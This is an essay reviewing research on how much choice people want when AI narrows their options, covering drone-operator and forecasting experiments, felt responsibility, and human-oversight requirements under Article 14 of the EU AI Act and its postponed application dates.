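Distrust of algorithms may be one reason people keep the choice, but it can't explain the quiz bets or the projects, where the alternative was another person. Schaap and colleagues found a significant preference for the human expert only in the dating experiment, and it was slight (an average of 3.5, where 4 is neutral). In a further experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, letting people adjust forecasts by up to five percentiles raised acceptance of the algorithm from 46% to 69%, and acceptance of an earlier participant's forecasts from 21% to 41%. People seem to want some influence over the result, whether it comes from an algorithm or a person.

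Overconfidence explains more. In the working paper by Owens and colleagues, it accounted for about two thirds of people's tendency to bet on themselves more than half the time, and the control premium accounted for the other third. In the shapes experiment, overconfidence accounted for roughly a fifth of the premium. Dietvorst and colleagues didn't subtract its effect, so many people who refused the unchangeable model may simply have thought they could do better. That is harder to believe of people who changed their minds when they could adjust the model by two percentiles, unless they didn't realize how little that could achieve.

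A wish to learn can't explain much of the preference for choosing in these experiments, because participants in the shapes experiment never saw the results of the choices they could have delegated, and people in the quiz experiment answered all their questions whichever way they bet. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that people may still have come to like choosing for themselves because it usually teaches them something. The trainees who judged snowshoes for themselves were later better at finding faults, so in real work a person who insists on deciding may be building a skill.

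People may also keep a choice because they dislike not knowing how good the alternative is, but the evidence is mixed. Owens and colleagues gave some participants much more information about their partner, including a practice score and how many earlier participants had answered the question correctly. The average individual premium didn't fall. But when the researchers pooled all the choices, the preference for betting on oneself almost disappeared in the best-informed group, partly because a few people kept betting on their partner even when the odds favored betting on themselves.

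What remains looks like a real preference, at least in some people, though researchers describe it differently. *Don't patronize me!* proposes that people want authorship, the sense of having helped bring about the result, which would explain why a tiny adjustment is enough. In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira reports experiments in France and Japan that compared the desires for power, independence from others and self-reliance. Only self-reliance mattered significantly. Picking from an AI's shortlist could give people a sense of authorship, but those who want to rely on themselves might find the shortlist almost as unwelcome as a single option.

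Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that people knew they were giving something up to keep control, because their estimates of how well they had delegated were about right on average. But people can know roughly how many mistakes they made without knowing that most came from keeping decisions they should have delegated.

### From a paid session to a working day

These premiums come from sessions of an hour or two at most, and several things change at work.

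People in the experiments gave up some of their own earnings to keep control. When a doctor insists on deciding, the patient bears most of the harm from any lost accuracy. The doctor might then demand less control, out of concern for the patient, or more, because they aren't giving up their own money and expect to be blamed for mistakes.

Choosing between two shapes also takes little effort and is probably more entertaining than watching an algorithm do it, whereas reading the fortieth scan of the afternoon is tiring. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues expect people to value choice less when choosing is unpleasant, perhaps so little that they would pay to avoid it. The preference for choosing didn't fade during their experiment. People delegated slightly less as the trials went on, and the decrease was statistically significant when they stood to lose money. It is unknown whether the preference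 would last through months of similar decisions.

The effect of larger stakes is also unclear. Bartling and colleagues found that the premium rose with the amount of money involved, which suggests it wouldn't disappear in important decisions. Schaap and colleagues found a small effect of control in an imagined investment but didn't detect it in a real one, although with £1 to invest, the higher return was worth only 18p more than the lower one.

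The biggest gap for designing option sets is that none of these experiments measured how much accuracy people would give up to avoid losing some of their options. The third forecasting experiment came closest, because in its second round people could choose to use the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them or rely on their own. But no participant could choose between a ten-percentile limit and free adjustment, and the researchers didn't vary how much accuracy people would lose by having more freedom. A direct test could let drone operators choose before each flight between a screen with two active buttons and one with six, and pay them for every drone they save. Varying how often the two-button screen includes the right action would show how much accuracy they would give up for the other four buttons. Repeating the offer over several weeks would show whether they kept making the same choice.

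## Real choices, token choices and responsibility

Ratings of autonomy measure only how much control people feel they have, which can differ from how much they actually have. In the forecasting experiments, many more people accepted a model once they could adjust each forecast by two percentiles. This made them feel in control, although such small changes could hardly affect the result. People can also feel restricted by a system that leaves them every option they would ever use.

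A *token choice* is one that is formally open but cannot change the outcome for the better. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the similar term "pseudo-options" for options that only seem to influence a system, such as a stop button that doesn't work. It distinguishes these from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line for fun. Rejecting the only active button on the drone screen falls between the two. It has a large effect, because it crashes a drone that would have survived, but Faas and colleagues call it a pseudo-choice because it could never resolve the emergency. It is a token choice under the definition used here because it can only make the outcome worse.

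A designer can estimate how much a choice could achieve. If the option set always includes the AI's top choice, the most a person can add to the AI's accuracy is

room for improvement = coverage − the AI's accuracy.

In the earlier worked example, the room for improvement is 92% − 80%, or 12 cases out of 100. In the first nine rounds of the drone experiment, both figures were 100%, so no group could do better than the AI. Even the people with six live buttons could only match it or do worse.

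### Four awkward cases

Suppose an employer replaces a screen of six working actions with one of the screens below. The table shows what the operator would lose.

| What the person can select | Felt control | Real control | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action, or "reject" | Falls clearly | Only the power to refuse remains | The AI's, minus mistaken refusals and plus justified ones |
| Two actions, one of them absurd | Probably falls less | Hardly more than with one action | Close to the AI's |
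| Six actions with the same effect | Probably doesn't fall | None over the result | The same whatever the person picks |
| Everything except what the person would never pick | Depends on whether they notice | Falls only if they would one day change their mind | Unchanged |

The value of a "reject" button depends on what happens when someone presses it. A doctor who rejects the only drug a system offers leaves the patient untreated, which is sometimes the best course, but if an operator rejects the only manoeuvre offered for a drone heading into trees, the drone crashes. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a person a "gate" if the process can't produce a result without their input, and a "switch" if it would run without them but they can step in and change it. The operator with one button is a gate, but only because a designer made the drone wait for a click, and having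 to click gives the operator no way to improve on the AI's judgement.

For the second screen, suppose that trees lie ahead and the live buttons are "fly higher" and "fly lower". Nobody seems to have tested how people feel about a choice like this. They may realize that only one option is sensible, but the popularity of the two-percentile adjustment suggests that even a little choice can matter a lot to people. Accuracy would be close to the AI's, since few people would steer into the trees. Accuracy and autonomy ratings can't detect a token choice, so a designer who looked only at those two measures might think this was the best screen of all.

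More buttons can affect people even when all the buttons do the same thing. In Barlas and Obhi's experiment, each button led to the same kind of tone, but intentional binding was still strongest with seven buttons. Two actions can also have the same effect on the accuracy score and still give the person a real choice. For example, flying left and flying right might both save the drone, while only one of them takes it over a playground.

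The last screen seems harmless if the person would never have picked the missing actions. Removing them would then cause no counterfactual harm and prevent no mistakes, assuming the person chooses among the remaining actions as before. But it is hard to know what someone would never pick. Even if an operator has never chosen "land immediately" in a thousand recorded flights, they might choose it on the next one if both propellers failed.

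### What a count of options misses

These cases suggest that the number of options is a poor guide to how autonomous someone is. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, offer a different test based on *domain-specific autonomy*, the capacity for self-governed action within a particular area of skill, such as diagnosing patients or flying drones. It consists of skilled competence, the ability to make informed judgements in that area, and authentic values, meaning that the goals and preferences guiding those judgements are really the person's own.

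Competence includes knowing when to doubt one's tools. Radiologists learn to recognise when an MRI scan is going wrong, for example because the patient has started to breathe, and they pause it. AI systems give few such signs. Without a sign that the AI may be unreliable on a case, an operator can't tell whether the options it offers are sound, and adding more options wouldn't help. Buijsman and colleagues suggest warning the user when a case is unlike the data the AI learned from, although they acknowledge that evidence that such warnings help is still lacking.

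Outside pressure can also make people afraid to use an option they formally have. NarxCare is an AI system that predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids may be addicted. It looks at everything the patient has bought, which can include painkillers for a pet. A doctor who knows about the pet has a good reason to overrule the system. Doctors have as many options as before, but those who prescribe more than the system advises get labelled as overprescribers, and may lose their licence or even face prosecution. Sterz and colleagues describe a milder version, in which people who must file a report after each override may leave a bad output alone because they fear they couldn't justify changing it.

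The second part, authentic values, matters most when the system shortens a long list. Buijsman and colleagues discuss a hiring manager who uses an AI filter to cut 250 applicants to five or six. She has several serious candidates to choose from, but if the filter is biased, her decision may conflict with her commitment to fairness. She may never find out, because she doesn't see which applicants it removed.

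AI support may also change people's values over time. In an experiment by Jakesch and others, which Buijsman and colleagues describe, people wrote about social media with help from a writing assistant that was biased for or against it. Their posts, and the opinions they gave afterwards, moved towards the assistant's. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30% when it didn't. Vicente and Matute found that people who had classified medical images with a biased AI kept making its errors when they no longer had its help. Neither experiment removed any options, so it is only a guess that a screen that never offers the most cautious action would gradually make caution seem odd. Buijsman and colleagues argue that people can't judge whether they agree with such a shift unless they can notice it. Greying out the restricted options makes the shift easier to notice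 than hiding them does.

Losing some choice doesn't always reduce autonomy by this test. Buijsman and colleagues describe a programmer who, after years with an AI assistant, writes code less well alone but produces better programs with it. Giving up autonomy in a small task can help someone achieve a larger goal of their own. An operator who mainly wants the drone to arrive safely might endorse the grey buttons for the same reason, provided they can tell when the AI is likely to be wrong.

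### Who felt responsible for the crash

After the unavoidable crash in the tenth round of the drone experiment, Faas and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone". They also asked about causality (whether the participant had caused the crash and could have prevented it) and about knowledge (whether they could have foreseen it and understood why it happened).

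Felt responsibility differed greatly between the groups (*H* = 98.87, *p* < .001). People with only one selectable action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, and those three groups didn't differ significantly from one another. The groups also differed in perceived causality (*H* = 58.58) and, less strongly, in perceived knowledge (*H* = 18.56). People without a choice felt less involved in causing the crash and less knowledgeable about it.

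It isn't clear whether they passed the responsibility on to anyone else. Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't differ between the groups. According to the abstract, ratings of the AI's responsibility didn't differ either, but the results section reports a significant difference between people with one option and people with six, without saying which group held the AI more responsible. If neither rating rose, the total responsibility that participants perceived fell.

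Participants held the AI about as responsible as its developer, and Faas and colleagues infer from this that participants treated the AI as a moral agent. The wording of the question doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because someone can agree that "the system was responsible for the crash" and mean only that it caused the crash, as worn brakes might.

Few participants refused to act. The four groups' rejections add up to 50, but the paper's discussion gives a total of 44 out of 2,800 decisions (274 participants would have made 2,740 decisions in ten rounds). By either count, people rejected all the actions less than 2% of the time. The one-option group did so most often, perhaps because they had no other way to disagree with the AI.

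The main result concerns how responsible people felt, which was a poor guide to how much control they had. Nobody could have prevented the tenth crash, whether they had six buttons or one. But the people with six had no way of knowing this, and some probably thought that another button would have worked. The people with one button therefore judged their own part more accurately. Those with several options had also crashed drones they could have saved, which may have made them readier to blame themselves for one they couldn't.

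### A dilemma for human oversight

Faas and colleagues see a dilemma in these results. The argument has three premises:

1. A person oversees the AI so that someone can answer for the outcome.
2. To answer for an outcome, a person needs to know enough about the situation and to have some causal influence over it.
3. The restriction that made people more accurate took away both.

If all three are true, a designer can have a safer drone or an overseer who is genuinely responsible for it, but not both.

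The first premise describes only one purpose of oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces in its current form, gives the aim as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't mention making someone answerable for those risks. If safety is the whole purpose, an overseer who has only one button but saves almost every drone has not failed, even though the drones would be at least as safe without an overseer.

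Sterz and colleagues argue that the two purposes are closely connected. An overseer can reliably reduce a risk only if they meet four conditions:

- *causal power*: they can do something that would avert the risk;
- *epistemic access*: they know enough about the situation, including what to do and when;
- *self-control*: they can decide on an action and carry it out;
- *fitting intentions*: they want to do the job properly.

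The first three are also the usual conditions for moral responsibility. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person with the right intentions, and a design that prevents people from being responsible also makes them ineffective. This argument is about the person's contribution. A system with an ineffective overseer can still be very safe if the AI rarely makes mistakes.

The second premise is widely accepted, but "causal influence" can be read too strongly. Suppose an operator studies the sensor readings, concludes that the drone must climb, and then finds that "fly higher" is the only available button. They press it for their own reasons, and would have done so even if the other five buttons had been available. It seems odd to say that they deserve less credit because those buttons were disabled. A lack of alternatives matters more when the person would otherwise have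 done something else, or when they press the button without forming any view. People can also agree to answer for things they don't control in detail, as a manager answers for a department. Sterz and colleagues warn that their account of moral responsibility is not a blueprint for legal responsibility.

The third premise is the weakest. Every group watched the same videos and saw the same highlighted readings, so the restriction didn't take away any information. It lowered people's belief that they knew enough, and the statistical evidence for that was weaker than for the other two effects. Their actual knowledge could suffer later if they never have to choose and so stop paying attention or never learn the task. People with one button still had causal influence, because they could save the drone or let it crash, but they had no way to correct the AI if it was wrong. The AI was never wrong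 in the first nine rounds. The dilemma is therefore most serious with an AI that sometimes removes the only safe action, because the operator would be formally responsible for a crash they couldn't prevent and could be made a scapegoat for it.

### Would two good options be enough?

The obvious solution is to leave people two well-chosen options, since people with two felt about as responsible as people with six. The risk, as Faas and colleagues recognise, is that designers will add a useless second button. This could be worse than providing only one button, because an operator who also has an absurd alternative may not realise how little control they have, and may accept the blame for decisions that the AI in effect made. The employer would benefit from this misunderstanding. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, criticise a similar use of the phrase "human in the loop".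 They compare it to greenwashing because it suggests that a system is safe without anyone examining what the person can do.

Faas and colleagues write that oversight would be ineffective if an AI left a person one suitable and one unsuitable action, and that it would then be unreasonable to hold that person responsible. But their own two-option screens fit this description, since only one action could save the drone in each of the first nine rounds. The choice still felt real because the wrong action was plausible, and people had to think and often chose wrongly. A plausible second option is enough to make a choice difficult, but the choice is worth having only if that option is sometimes better than the first.

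A designer can check this before using the system by counting how often the AI's top-ranked option is wrong and another option in the set is right, which gives the room for improvement. The designer can then test how often people find the better option in those cases. If they rarely do, they have a choice but lack the knowledge to use it, which is a failure of epistemic access rather than causal power. Seven seconds may be too short for anyone to use the choice well. Sterz and colleagues list time pressure among the factors that undermine oversight, and they think a person who can override the AI for only a split second may lose causal power as well.

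Some designs never present a person with only one option. Sterz and colleagues describe a system based on conformal prediction that acts automatically when the option set has one member and refers the decision to a person only when it has several. Nobody then has to approve a decision they couldn't have changed. But no person reviews the automatic decisions, so the system's mistakes in those cases go through unless someone monitors the system as a whole.

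Buijsman and colleagues prefer to give the person and the AI separate work. They cite a study of breast cancer screening in which one radiologist and one AI system examined the images independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either suspected cancer, the patient went for further tests. Screening became more efficient and more sensitive, and the radiologist kept a full choice and regular practice. This works when an unnecessary test is much less serious than a missed tumour. It wouldn't work when the two judgements can call for incompatible actions, such as flying a drone left or right.

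People could also influence decisions in advance through what Baum and Laux call "anticipatory" control, in which a person sets limits on what a system may do before it runs and revises them with experience. A drone operator who can't weigh six actions in seven seconds could still decide before a week's flights which actions the AI may remove, and change the rules after reviewing the flights. That would give the operator real influence over the option sets, even though each emergency left only one or two actions to choose from.

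### What European law requires

Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. (Whether a delivery drone's control screen would be one is a separate question.) Developers must build such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's text, the people assigned to this job must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it;
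- remain aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output;
- stop the system safely.

The fourth ability is hard to reconcile with strict restriction. If the option set counts as the system's output, an overseer who can't choose anything outside it can't override it. Lenient restriction avoids this problem. A strict system might still comply if the overseer could turn it off and take manual control, since the article also mentions deciding not to use the system. Developers could also cite the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" to argue that a particular task calls for less oversight.

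Putting a person in front of the screen is unlikely to satisfy Article 14, which *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets as requiring the ability to override. The paper also describes draft European Commission guidelines on the related question of which systems count as high-risk. Under the draft, adding a person doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't in fact overturn its output. Baum and Laux likewise hold that legal oversight requires real preparedness and the capacity to intervene. By their definitions, a compulsory click makes someone a gate, but Article 14 requires someone who can correct the system.

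Article 14 protects the overseer's ability to override the system, but the overseer need not be the person who chooses from the option set. A hospital that restricted its doctors to two drugs and let a senior pharmacist overrule the system might satisfy the article without giving the doctors any more freedom. The article also doesn't explicitly require anyone to see which options the system removed, although it would be hard to interpret an option set correctly without knowing this. Sterz and colleagues point out a similar gap, since the list covers understanding a system's output but doesn't mention its input. They regard the list as a loose collection of useful items, too vague to determine whether oversight is effective in a given case.

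As of December 2026, these requirements don't yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law published in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Most systems already in use by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

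The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A developer who follows an official harmonised standard can presume that a system meets the corresponding legal requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they have since published one standard for high-risk systems, on how AI companies manage quality. The others, including any that would define what a real ability to override looks like on a screen, are still in development.
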